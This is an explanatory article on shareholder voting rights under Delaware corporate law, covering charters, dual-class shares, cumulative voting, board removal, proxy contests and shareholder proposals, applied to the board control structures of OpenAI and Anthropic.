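# Who can vote, elect and replace boards at AI labs: shareholder rights and their limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

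## What does owning a share entitle you to?

Shareholder rights are the legal powers that come with owning part of a company. In an ordinary American business, the most important is the vote on who sits on the board of directors, the group that has legal authority over the company and appoints its chief executive. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both have investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars, but those investors cannot choose most of the board at either company. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. At Anthropic, a body of trustees with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the vote on most other questions. Ordinary corporation law allows both arrangements because it gives the people who write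 a company's founding document a great deal of freedom.

### The corporation and its rulebook

A corporation is legally separate from the people who own and run it. It can own property, sign contracts, borrow and go to court in its own name. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, it begins to exist when its founders file a certificate of incorporation with the state, and it continues indefinitely unless the certificate sets an end date. Shareholders do not have to pay the corporation's debts unless the certificate or their own conduct makes them liable, so they can usually lose only what they paid for their shares.

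A share is a unit of ownership in a corporation. It gives the shareholder a set of rights against the corporation, but not ownership of its assets. A person with 1% of Anthropic's shares, for example, does not own 1% of its computers, which belong to the corporation. The shareholder's rights depend largely on the certificate of incorporation, commonly called the charter.

The charter states the corporation's name, its purpose and the number of shares it may issue. If there is more than one kind of share, the charter also sets out the powers of each. The bylaws are the internal rules on meetings, nominations and voting. They can cover almost anything to do with running the company, but a bylaw that conflicts with the charter has no force. Bylaws are easier to change than the charter. Shareholders with a vote can amend them, and many charters let the board do so too. Amending the charter usually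 requires both board and shareholder approval, so anyone who wants a power to last will try to get it into the charter.

Directors act as a group, normally by majority vote at a meeting, and need not own shares. Officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, run the company day to day. The roles are easy to confuse at young companies because one person often holds several. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, one of its directors, and a member of the co-founders' company that casts the 50.1%. He could lose any one of these positions without automatically losing the others.

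Both labs have their headquarters in California, but Delaware law governs their boards. Anyone may set up a corporation in Delaware without living or doing business there, and American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, such as who votes, how directors take office, and what duties directors owe and to whom. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI Group, the company that runs OpenAI's business and in which investors hold shares. Delaware accepted OpenAI Group's charter on 28 October 2025, according to Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI promised to stay in California, but even that agreement describes its directors' duties as duties under Delaware law.

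### Money and votes

A share can carry both a claim on money and a vote. The claim on money covers a portion of any dividend, which is a payment the board chooses to make to shareholders, and a portion of whatever remains if the company closes and pays its creditors. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, so the claim and the vote go together by default.

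Each share carries one vote by default, but section 151 of the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows a charter to create several classes of shares, with full, limited or no votes and different rights to money. In 1977, Delaware's Supreme Court upheld voting restrictions in the charter of the Providence and Worcester Company. Chief Justice Herrmann observed that the default and its exception had stood substantially unchanged since 1901, and that Delaware companies had restricted votes even before that.

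A shareholder's portion of the votes can differ widely from their portion of the dividends. Suppose a company has issued 100 shares, of which Ines, the founder, holds 10, Paul holds 30 and Ruth holds 60. If all the shares are alike, Ruth can fill every seat on the board alone. If the charter instead puts Ines's shares in a separate class with twenty votes each, while the other ninety carry one vote each and all shares earn equal dividends, Ines has 200 of the 290 votes but receives only a tenth of the dividends.

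| Holder | Shares | Part of a $1,000 dividend | Votes, one class | Votes, two classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 10 | $100 | 10 (10%) | 200 (69%) |
| Paul | 30 | $300 | 30 (30%) | 30 (10%) |
| Ruth | 60 | $600 | 60 (60%) | 60 (21%) |

Ines owns a tenth of the company but has more than two thirds of the votes. Several large technology firms have this structure, which is called dual-class.

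But extra votes per share give a founder less control as the company issues more shares. If the firm sells 900 new one-vote shares to the public, Ines has 200 votes out of 1,190, or about 17%. A charter can prevent this by fixing the founder's percentage of the vote instead of the number of votes per share. Suppose the firm returns to the original 100 equal shares and Ines gets one additional share that pays nothing and always carries 50.1% of the total vote. That share counts for about 100.4 votes when there are 100 ordinary votes, and about 1,004 when there are 1,000. Ines keeps a majority however many shares the firm sells and, unless the charter attaches a condition, even after selling all ten of her ordinary shares.

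A company can also reserve board seats for one class of shares without changing the general vote. Section 141(d), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, lets a charter give any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors. Our firm could have five directors and create a single share, with no dividends and no other vote, whose holder elects three of them. That holder could be an outsider with no money in the firm.

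Anthropic combines a fixed-percentage share with a seat-electing share. When the company filed to go public, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that its charter creates five classes of common stock and that only one was for sale to the public. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it gave investors shortly before the sale, each Class A share has one vote. Class N shares, which mainly belong to business partners, have the same claim on money but no vote except where the law requires one. The Trust's Class T share and the founders' Class F share have no claim on money, but together they can decide who fills every board seat.

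At OpenAI Group, a shareholder's financial stake is likewise separate from the power to appoint directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that all equity holders own the same type of stock, which rises in value proportionally, but this describes only their financial interest. The Foundation has a 26% economic stake, plus a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, regardless of the size of that stake. This class is also named Class N but is unrelated to Anthropic's. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds those shares, so holders of the other 74% cannot appoint any.

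### What the board decides and what shareholders decide

Even a shareholder with a full vote does not run the company. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law places the business of every corporation "under the direction of a board of directors", except where the law or the charter provides otherwise. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide, calls this the law's "central mandate" and adds that courts defer to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully. According to H2O, a library of open casebooks for law students, shareholders do not run the business, their rights to oversee it are weak, and every other American state has an equivalent of section 141.

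What shareholders do have is a vote on directors, at an annual meeting, and a vote on a short list of changes so large that they alter the company itself:

- Amending the charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board must first pass a resolution recommending the change, and shareholders then vote on it. A few minor amendments, such as a new company name, need no shareholder vote.
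- Merging with another company, which under the Delaware Code normally takes a majority of the outstanding shares that have a vote.
- Selling all or substantially all of the company's assets, under section 271 of the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter.
- Dissolving the company. Here too, under the Delaware Code's *Dissolution generally; procedure* (2021), the board ordinarily proposes and the shareholders vote, although voting shareholders who agree unanimously in writing can do it without the board.

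The usual threshold is a majority of all the votes that exist, not just those cast, so a shareholder who doesn't vote in effect votes no. On most of these questions, the board has to propose a change before shareholders can vote on it, so shareholders have a veto but very little power to start anything. If Ruth, in the one-class version of the invented firm, wants a merger that the board opposes, 60% of the votes won't be enough to make it happen. She has to replace the directors and hope that the new ones propose it.

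Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a charter amendment that would worsen the special rights of one class of shares also needs a majority vote within that class, even if the charter gives the class no vote. In the two-class version of the firm, Ines can carry almost any ordinary resolution with her 200 votes out of 290. But if she and the board tried to amend the charter so that the ninety ordinary shares received half the dividend, Paul and Ruth would vote as a separate class, and Ruth's 60 votes out of 90 would be enough to block the change. This protection is one reason why Anthropic describes its Class N shares as having no vote "except as otherwise required by law". It covers only the rights attached to the shares and gives their holders no influence over what the company does.

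The board and the officers it appoints make an AI lab's business decisions, including controversial ones such as whether to release a model, delay a training run or turn down a military customer. Shareholders cannot dictate these decisions. Those who dislike one can complain, sell their shares, or try to elect different directors if their shares allow it.

The words "except where the charter provides otherwise" leave room to shift some of the board's authority, and OpenAI has used that room. Its agreement with the California Attorney General refers to a charter clause, framed under section 141(a), that requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests. The same agreement confirms that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board, which is outside OpenAI Group's board, can require precautions "up to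 and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation is also a shareholder, but this power comes from a contract and a committee, so an investor who bought the same number of shares would not acquire it.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware has offered since 1 August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors have different duties from those of an ordinary corporation. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that directors of an ordinary corporation work for the long-term benefit of shareholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Under the Delaware Code's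 *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status alone does not give the public a vote for directors, even if the company's stated beneficiary is humanity. Customers and people who lose their jobs to the product get no vote either. Directors do not owe any of these people a legal duty on account of the public benefit, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance competing interests. In a PBC with one ordinary class of shares, shareholders would elect the board and could remove it, as at any other company. Any protection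 that Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation offer against this shareholder control comes from their special shares.

Unlike a company with shareholders, a nonprofit has no owners. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) set up OpenAI, Inc. as a "non-stock corporation", meaning that it could not issue shares. Under the Delaware Code, nobody has a right to the profits or assets of this type of nonprofit. It can earn a great deal of money, but any surplus must serve its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits humanity, and not "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted that phrase when its signatories objected to an earlier plan to restructure the company.

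Donors to a nonprofit get no shares in return, and no investor can take one over by buying it. Delaware law lets a nonprofit have members who vote as shareholders would, but it doesn't have to give them a vote, and many nonprofits let the sitting directors choose their successors. Outside pressure comes chiefly from state attorneys general, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, so OpenAI had to satisfy two of them before it could reorganise in 2025. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general obtained a promise of advance notice of significant changes in governance. A nonprofit can still own shares in a business. The OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., has no owners itself, but it holds shares in a company with many owners and appoints that company's board.

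## How do shareholders elect and remove directors in an ordinary company?

In an ordinary Delaware company, shareholders elect the directors at an annual meeting, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director between annual meetings. Most of these rules are defaults that the charter or bylaws can change, and a company can shield its board in several ways.

### The annual meeting

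Directors stay in office until their successors take over, so a board that expects to lose an election has a reason to delay it. Section 211 of the Delaware Code limits the delay. Any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order an annual meeting if the board has not held one within 30 days after the scheduled date or, if no date was set, within 13 months after the last annual meeting. The court can set the time and place, and the shares represented there are enough for a valid vote, so the board's allies cannot block the meeting by staying away.

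The board must set a record date between 10 and 60 days before a normal meeting, and only people who own shares on that date can vote. Someone who sells their shares the next day can still vote at that meeting, even though the buyer now has the financial stake in the company. Shareholders must also get between 10 and 60 days' notice of the meeting.

Few shareholders of a large company attend its meetings in person. Section 212 lets them give someone else a proxy, or authority to cast their vote. A proxy lapses after three years unless it provides for a longer period. In practice, the company sends every shareholder a proxy card, and those who return it authorise people chosen by the company to vote their shares following the instructions on the card. At most listed companies, the result is clear from the proxies before the meeting starts.

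A meeting also needs a quorum, meaning a minimum number of shares present in person or by proxy. The default is a majority of the shares entitled to vote, but the charter or bylaws can lower it to as little as one third.

### Plurality, majority and cumulative voting

Under section 216, directors win by plurality unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, which means the candidates with the most votes take the seats even if none has a majority. Most elections have exactly as many candidates as seats, so a single vote in favour is enough to elect a candidate. Shareholders who dislike a candidate can withhold their votes, but under plurality voting this cannot keep the candidate off the board.

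Many listed companies have therefore adopted a majority-vote rule for elections without a rival candidate, under which a director needs more votes for than against. A sitting director who loses still stays on until a successor takes the seat. Companies usually address this by having directors agree in advance to resign if they lose, and the remaining directors decide whether to accept the resignation. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code allows a director to make such a resignation irrevocable. If shareholders adopt a bylaw that sets the vote needed to elect a director, the board cannot later repeal it.

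Directors rarely fail these votes. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) covered 8,167 votes on individual directors by May 2026, and the director received less than half of the votes cast in only 18 of them, about one in 450. The lowest result was 16%, for a director of the electronics manufacturer Jabil whom shareholders thought sat on too many boards. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) reported average support of 95% across the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American listed companies. Proposals for a stricter rule, which would make defeated directors leave within nine months, won only 14.8% support on average, according to Westcott's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026).

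Under plurality voting, whoever controls most of the votes can fill every seat. Section 214 lets a charter provide for cumulative voting instead, which can help minority shareholders win some of the seats. Each shareholder gets a number of votes equal to their shares multiplied by the number of seats, and can put all of them on one candidate.

Suppose the invented firm with 100 equal shares, of which Ines holds 10, Paul 30 and Ruth 60, is electing five directors. Under ordinary plurality voting, each share carries one vote for each seat. Ruth elects the whole board by giving 60 votes to each of her five candidates, because nobody else's candidate can get more than 40. Under cumulative voting, Ruth has 300 votes in total, Paul has 150 and Ines has 50.

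| Holder | Plurality voting | Seats | Cumulative voting | Seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 10 votes for each of 5 candidates | 0 | 50 votes for 1 candidate | 0 |
| Paul | 30 votes for each of 5 candidates | 0 | 150 votes for 1 candidate | 1 |
| Ruth | 60 votes for each of 5 candidates | 5 | 75 votes for each of 4 candidates | 4 |

Ruth cannot keep Paul's candidate out, because she would need at least 750 votes to give five candidates 150 each. If Paul and Ines pool their 200 votes and put 100 on each of two candidates, they win two seats and Ruth wins the other three.

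The same reasoning gives the general threshold. Suppose shareholders vote S shares to fill N seats, and a minority with b shares puts all its votes on one candidate, who then has b × N votes. The other shareholders have (S − b) × N votes, and to fill every seat they must spread them over N candidates, which leaves S − b votes for each. The minority is sure of a seat if b × N is greater than S − b, which simplifies to b being greater than S ÷ (N + 1). With 100 shares and five seats, that means 17 shares. Two seats take twice the threshold, or 34 shares, which is why Paul needs Ines.

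The fewer seats each election fills, the larger a minority must be to win one. With nine seats to fill at once, a minority needs more than 10% of the votes to win a seat. If the company elects only three of its nine directors each year, the minority needs more than 25%.

Cumulative voting has few supporters today. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, proposed it at several companies in 2026, the first time it had been on ballots since 2019, and Westcott found that the proposals averaged 3% support. The companies objected that a small minority could elect "special interest" directors out of proportion to its stake. The disproportion would be modest, since a minority with 17% of the votes would get one seat on a five-person board, or 20%. Low turnout would widen the gap between stake and board representation, because only shares that are voted count.

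### Removal, vacancies and written consent

Shareholders can remove a director between annual meetings. Under section 141(k) of the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can remove any director, or the whole board, "with or without cause". Cause means something like serious misconduct. Because none is required, Ruth, with 60% of the votes, could dismiss all five directors because she dislikes their strategy. As with a merger, the majority is counted from all shares entitled to vote, not just those voted, which makes removal much harder at a company with thousands of small shareholders.

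Directors cannot remove one another. According to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk the board in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010) because it conflicted with section 141(k). The court can remove a director under section 225, but only after a felony conviction connected with the director's duties or a judgment that the director was disloyal to the company. It must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm.

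Section 228 lets shareholders act without a meeting by signing a written consent. The signatures must represent as many votes as the action would need at a meeting where every share voted. Ruth could sign one document that removes all five directors and names their replacements, deliver it to the company, and control the board the same day. Paul and Ines would be entitled to prompt notice afterwards, but not to advance warning. At a company with many shareholders, the organisers have 60 days from the first consent they deliver to collect the rest.

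Under section 211, unless every shareholder signs, a written consent can replace the annual election only if all the seats are vacant and the consent fills them. Ruth therefore has to remove the old directors first, or use a single document that removes them and then elects their replacements.

A charter can abolish written consent, and many listed companies' charters do. Shareholders who want a new board must then wait for the annual meeting or get a special meeting, which only the board and anyone else authorised by the charter or bylaws can call. By July 2026, four in five companies in the S&P 500 let shareholders with a big enough holding call one, as did 54% of those in the Russell 3000, according to Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Shareholders voted on 38 proposals to allow written consent that season. Support averaged 36.2%, and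 three proposals won a majority.

When a director dies, resigns or loses office, section 223 lets the remaining directors fill the seat by majority vote, even if only one is left. They can fill newly created seats the same way. This keeps a company running, but it also lets a board choose many of its own members between elections. If the directors in office make up less than a majority of the full board, holders of 10% of the votes can ask the court to order an election. If no directors remain, any officer or shareholder can call a meeting or go to court.

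Different rules apply to directors elected by one class of shares. By default, when one of their seats falls vacant, the other directors elected by that class fill it. Only that class can remove those directors without cause. In the version of the invented firm where a single share elects three of the five directors, Ruth could not remove those three over a disagreement, even if she owned every ordinary share. This is the background rule for the Trust's Class T share at Anthropic.

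Cumulative voting also restricts removal, since otherwise the majority could dismiss a minority's director the day after the election. Shareholders cannot remove a director without cause if the votes against removal would be enough to elect that director in a cumulative election of the whole board, unless they are removing the entire board. Paul's 150 votes protect his director under this rule. Ruth could remove all five directors at once, but Paul would win his seat back at the next cumulative vote.

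### Why a staggered board takes two elections to replace

A company with a staggered board elects only some of its directors each year. Section 141(d) allows up to three groups, each with a term of up to three years. A company can set up this system in its charter, its first bylaws or a later bylaw adopted by shareholders. Anthropic's board is due to become staggered.

Suppose a board has nine directors in three groups of three, with one group elected each year. A challenger who wins every contest at the 2027 annual meeting gets three seats, and the six older directors can still outvote the newcomers. The challenger has to win again in 2028 to hold six of the nine seats. Someone who starts a campaign just before an annual meeting therefore needs about a year to take control, and someone who starts just after one may need more than two.

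If a board is staggered, shareholders can remove directors before their terms end only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. Some companies without a staggered board have also tried to limit removal to cause. In 2015, the Court of Chancery struck down such provisions in the charter and bylaws of Vaalco Energy, an oil company. Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Vaalco Energy, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2016) explains that a company needs a staggered board or cumulative voting to limit removal to cause.

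The delay matters most in a hostile takeover, in which a bidder tries to buy a company against its board's wishes. *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016) notes that up to 13 months can pass between annual meetings. Few bidders will keep an offer open for that long, so the board can refuse. But if shareholders can enlarge the board and fill the new seats themselves, they can take control without removing anyone. For example, a challenger with a majority of the votes could expand a nine-member board to nineteen and elect ten allies. Companies that rely on a staggered board usually prevent this in the charter or bylaws.

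Shareholders generally dislike the arrangement. Proposals to end it were the most popular of any kind in 2026, according to Gibson Dunn. Eight went to a vote and all won a majority, with support averaging 82.7%.

### How an outsider wins a seat at a listed company

Most large listed companies have nobody in Ruth's position. The votes are spread among thousands of holders, so an investor who wants new directors has to persuade other shareholders. A campaign to elect rival candidates is called a proxy contest, because the two sides compete for shareholders' proxies.

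Shareholders who want to elect their own candidates must first nominate them. The bylaws set a nomination window, typically about three to four months before the anniversary of the last annual meeting, and require detailed information about the candidates and their backers. A board can reject a nomination notice that contains mistakes. Westcott reported that several companies agreed in 2026 to give shareholders a "right to cure", meaning a fair chance to correct such errors.

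The challenger then sends shareholders a proxy statement and its own proxy card. Until August 2022, a shareholder voting by card had to choose between the board's list of candidates and the challenger's, according to Axios' *Activists' Pyrrhic victory on proxy voting rules* (2024). Both sides must now use a universal proxy card, which names every candidate and lets shareholders choose from both lists. The challenger must also seek votes from holders of at least 67% of the voting power, so it cannot approach only a few friendly funds. Activist investors had lobbied for the universal card, but they won a smaller proportion of seats after it was introduced, possibly because it makes it easy to elect one of the challenger's candidates as a warning and keep the rest of the board.

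Large funds often decide the vote. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street run index funds, which hold shares in every company in an index for as long as the company stays in it. An index fund that is unhappy with a board cannot sell its shares, but it can vote against the directors. Many institutions also buy recommendations from voting advisers, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. These firms have lost some influence, at least on executive pay. In the first half of 2026, pay plans that ISS opposed still won 74% support on average, Westcott found. Several states have passed laws that burden advisers who recommend voting against a board. ISS and Glass Lewis have persuaded federal courts to block the Texas, Indiana and Kansas laws for now.

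The best-known recent contest took place at the oil company ExxonMobil in 2021. Engine No. 1, a hedge fund founded the year before, owned about 0.02% of the shares, worth roughly $40 million. It nominated four candidates for a board of twelve and won three seats. Exxon was incorporated in New Jersey, not Delaware, but the basic conditions described above still applied. Every share had one vote, and all twelve seats were up for election at once.

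Engine No. 1 had too few votes to win alone, so it had to persuade much larger investors. Exxon had lost more than $22 billion in 2020, and its shares had done worse than its competitors' for years. The fund argued that the board had spent too much on poor projects and had no serious plan for a fall in demand for oil. It also said that Exxon's independent directors lacked experience in the energy industry, and put forward candidates who had it. Some large pension funds backed the campaign early. ISS and Glass Lewis each endorsed some of the candidates, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together held about a fifth of the company, each voted for some of them. Climate change drew most of the publicity, but the financial argument probably made the campaign acceptable to funds that rarely vote against a board.

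Exxon's management has since regained much of its support. In 2026, shareholders approved a move to Texas with 71.2% of the vote, although ISS and Glass Lewis opposed it. Exxon had introduced a programme that lets individual investors vote automatically with the board's recommendations. A proposal for an independent chair won 15.2%, its lowest in the 16 years shareholders had voted on it, according to Westcott.

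Contests that reach a vote are now rare. Stoyanov (2026), in *M&A and AI Shape Shareholder Activism in 2026*, reports 12 at American companies in the first half of 2026, a third fewer than a year earlier and two thirds fewer than in the first half of 2024. Activists gained 85 board seats in that period, 84 through settlements with the company and only one, Governance Intelligence notes, in a contested vote.

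Some boards concede to shareholders before anyone nominates a rival candidate. Norwegian Cruise Line added five independent directors after the hedge fund Elliott Management publicly demanded changes, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026). The travel company TripAdvisor gave the fund Starboard Value four seats on a board of ten in a settlement. The number of contested votes therefore understates shareholders' power. But these boards risked losing an election if they refused, and a board whose seats outsiders cannot win has much less reason to settle.

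### Shareholder proposals after the changes of 2025 and 2026

A proxy contest is expensive, so most shareholders who want to influence a board use a cheaper method. Under Rule 14a-8, a federal rule from 1942, a listed company must include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials and let the other shareholders vote on it. Most proposals are only requests, so a board can legally ignore one that passes. The rule does not let shareholders use the company's materials to nominate directors.

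Companies can leave out some proposals, such as those about ordinary business. Until late 2025, a company that wanted to do this normally asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, to confirm that they would not object. In 2025, the staff turned down 89 of the 290 requests they answered, according to Gibson Dunn.

That system has ended. On 17 November 2025, the staff announced that they would stop reviewing almost all of these requests. A company could still get a letter of no objection, but only if it declared that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out, and the staff would not check this. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) ended those letters too, on 14 August 2026. A company must still notify the SEC when it leaves out a proposal, but it gets no reply.

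The first season under the new approach was less dramatic than many shareholders had feared. Gibson Dunn counted 640 proposals, down from 802 in 2025. Companies excluded 26% of them, up from 25% the year before. Of the 388 that went to a vote, 29 won a majority. Eleven proposals concerned artificial intelligence, and the six that went to a vote averaged 7.9% support.

With no one else to rule on these disputes, shareholders sued six companies for leaving out their proposals. Three of the companies settled. A federal court in Massachusetts ordered the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal on deforestation, while a court in Washington refused to order the insurers Chubb and UnitedHealth to include the proposals they had left out. A pension fund with lawyers can afford to sue, but that is rarely realistic for an individual with a few thousand dollars' worth of shares.

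On 16 September 2026, the SEC (2026) went further and proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. The agency argues that the rule exceeds its authority and has discouraged states from writing their own. State law and each company's charter and bylaws would then decide whether shareholders can put proposals on the ballot. But no state requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. State rules might resemble the one in Texas, which Westcott reports lets companies restrict proposals to shareholders who have held $1 million of stock, or 3% of the shares, for at least six months.

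The SEC also wants to change how companies can use proxies when a shareholder raises a proposal at the meeting itself. At present, a company often cannot use the proxies it has collected to vote against a proposal that it left off its proxy card. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would let companies do so more often, but individual shareholders could opt out. In *Lobby Day*, an activist's case against the plan, McRitchie (2026) objects that this would treat silence as consent. McRitchie also points out that the SEC estimated savings of about $39.6 million a year for companies but put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule.

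As of early December 2026, Rule 14a-8 remains in force. The SEC stopped taking comments on 20 November. Westcott expected in August that any change would come too late for the 2027 annual meetings, but McRitchie warned on 1 December that a final vote could still come before those meetings.

### How courts protect the vote

Boards set meeting dates, create seats and issue shares, and can use any of these powers to avoid losing an election. Delaware courts therefore ask both whether a board had the power to act and whether it used that power for a fair purpose.

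The leading case is *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971). A group of shareholders was preparing a proxy contest for the annual meeting in January 1972. The board changed the bylaws, moved the meeting to early December 1971 and put it in Cortland, a small town in upstate New York. The statute allowed these changes, but they left the challengers too little time to campaign. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the original date and held that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible".

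In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corporation* (1988), the Court of Chancery applied the idea to a board that meant well. Atlas had a staggered board of seven, and its charter allowed up to fifteen directors. Blasius, which owned about 9% of the shares, tried to get around the staggered board by asking other shareholders for written consents to add eight seats and fill them with its own candidates, which would have given it eight of the fifteen seats. The Atlas board quickly added two seats and filled them itself, so that Blasius could win no more than six. The court accepted that the directors honestly believed Blasius's plans would hurt the company, but ruled against them because a board that acts mainly to stop shareholders from voting effectively needs a "compelling justification". It did not accept the directors' belief that shareholders were about to make a mistake as such a justification.

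Very few boards could meet that standard, so later courts were often reluctant to apply it. The Supreme Court settled on a more flexible test in *Coster v. UIP Companies* (2023). UIP was a private property company with two equal shareholders, Marion Coster and Steven Schwat. They could not agree on new directors, so the existing directors, who sided with Schwat, stayed in office. Coster asked a court to appoint a custodian, an outsider who takes over a deadlocked company. Before it ruled, the board sold new shares to a long-serving employee, Peter Bonnell. The sale gave him a third of the company, cut Coster's stake from half to a third and ended the deadlock.

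Under the *Coster* test, the board must first show that it faced a real threat to an important interest of the company and acted for proper reasons, not to keep its members in office. It must then show that its response was reasonable and neither forced shareholders to vote a certain way nor made it impossible for them to win. UIP's board passed because the courts found that a custodian with broad powers could have wrecked the business, and that the directors had also wanted to keep an old promise to give Bonnell a stake. Coster lost her equal vote even though the courts had examined the board's motives closely.

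## What do dividends, information rights and lawsuits add to the vote?

Shareholders who cannot win an election can still receive dividends, inspect some company records, sue directors and sell their shares. None of this lets them choose a director, except with some preferred stock. These rights make it harder for a board to hide serious failures or enrich its friends, but they do little for a shareholder who simply disagrees with the board's decisions.

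### Why shareholders can rarely force a dividend

Under section 170 of Delaware's corporation law, the board decides whether to pay a dividend and how large it is. The law limits the amount but doesn't require any dividend. A company can pay dividends from its surplus, which is roughly its assets minus its debts and its capital. Capital is often just the small nominal value of the company's shares. If the invented firm has assets of $5,000, debts of $3,000 and capital of $100, its surplus is $1,900. It could pay the $1,000 dividend in the earlier example, but Ines, Paul and Ruth have no right to the money until the board declares the dividend.

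Delaware courts order a dividend only if shareholders prove fraud or a gross abuse of the board's discretion. The best-known successful suit is Michigan's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). Henry Ford, who held a majority of the company, stopped its special dividends in 1916 even though it was extremely profitable, because he wanted to cut car prices and employ more people. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10%, sued. Michigan's Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million, reasoning that a business exists primarily for its shareholders' profit. But the court refused to stop Ford's plans for a huge new plant, so the Dodges got money but no say in the business. A similar suit would probably be harder to win at Anthropic or OpenAI Group, because PBC directors are supposed to weigh reasons like Ford's.

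Preferred stock can give its holders more leverage. Its dividends are often cumulative, so missed payments build up and the company must pay them all before ordinary shareholders get anything. Under many charters, if the company misses six quarterly payments, preferred shareholders can also elect two extra directors until it catches up. On a board of five, that would give them two seats out of seven.

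Some charters go further, as at the film company Allied Artists, where missed dividends entitled preferred shareholders to elect a majority of the board. Another company, Kalvex, bought just over half of the preferred stock and took control while owning almost none of the ordinary shares. The new directors left the dividends unpaid, which kept them in power. In *Baron v. Allied Artists* (1975), the Court of Chancery refused to order a new election because the company had tax debts to settle first, but said the board had to pay the arrears as soon as it prudently could.

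Investors in young technology companies rarely get a clause that gives them extra board seats when dividends are in arrears. According to Forge Global, a marketplace for private companies' shares, the preferred stock that Anthropic sold in May 2026 had a non-cumulative 6% dividend. If the board didn't declare it in a given year, the investors had no claim to it later, so no arrears could build up and trigger extra board seats.

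Buyers of Anthropic's public shares are unlikely to receive dividends soon either. The company's October 2026 filing included no plans to pay them in the near term, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but also had roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. A court would almost certainly accept those commitments as a reason to keep the money.

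### What records shareholders can inspect

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder, however small, demand to see certain company records. The demand must be in writing and under oath, and the shareholder must have a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. Valuing shares that have no market price is a proper purpose. So is investigating mismanagement, if the shareholder has some evidence that it may have happened. If the company refuses or doesn't answer within five business days, the shareholder can sue for the records in the Court of Chancery.

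Moral objections to a company's business may not be enough to get its records. Charles Pillsbury, who opposed the Vietnam War, bought shares in Honeywell, a Delaware company that made munitions, and asked for its shareholder list and its records on weapons. In 1971, Minnesota's Supreme Court turned him down because his request came from political beliefs rather than concern about his investment. A shareholder who wanted an AI lab's records on military contracts could face the same objection. The shareholder might have a stronger argument at a PBC, where directors have to consider more than money, but would still need some evidence of wrongdoing.

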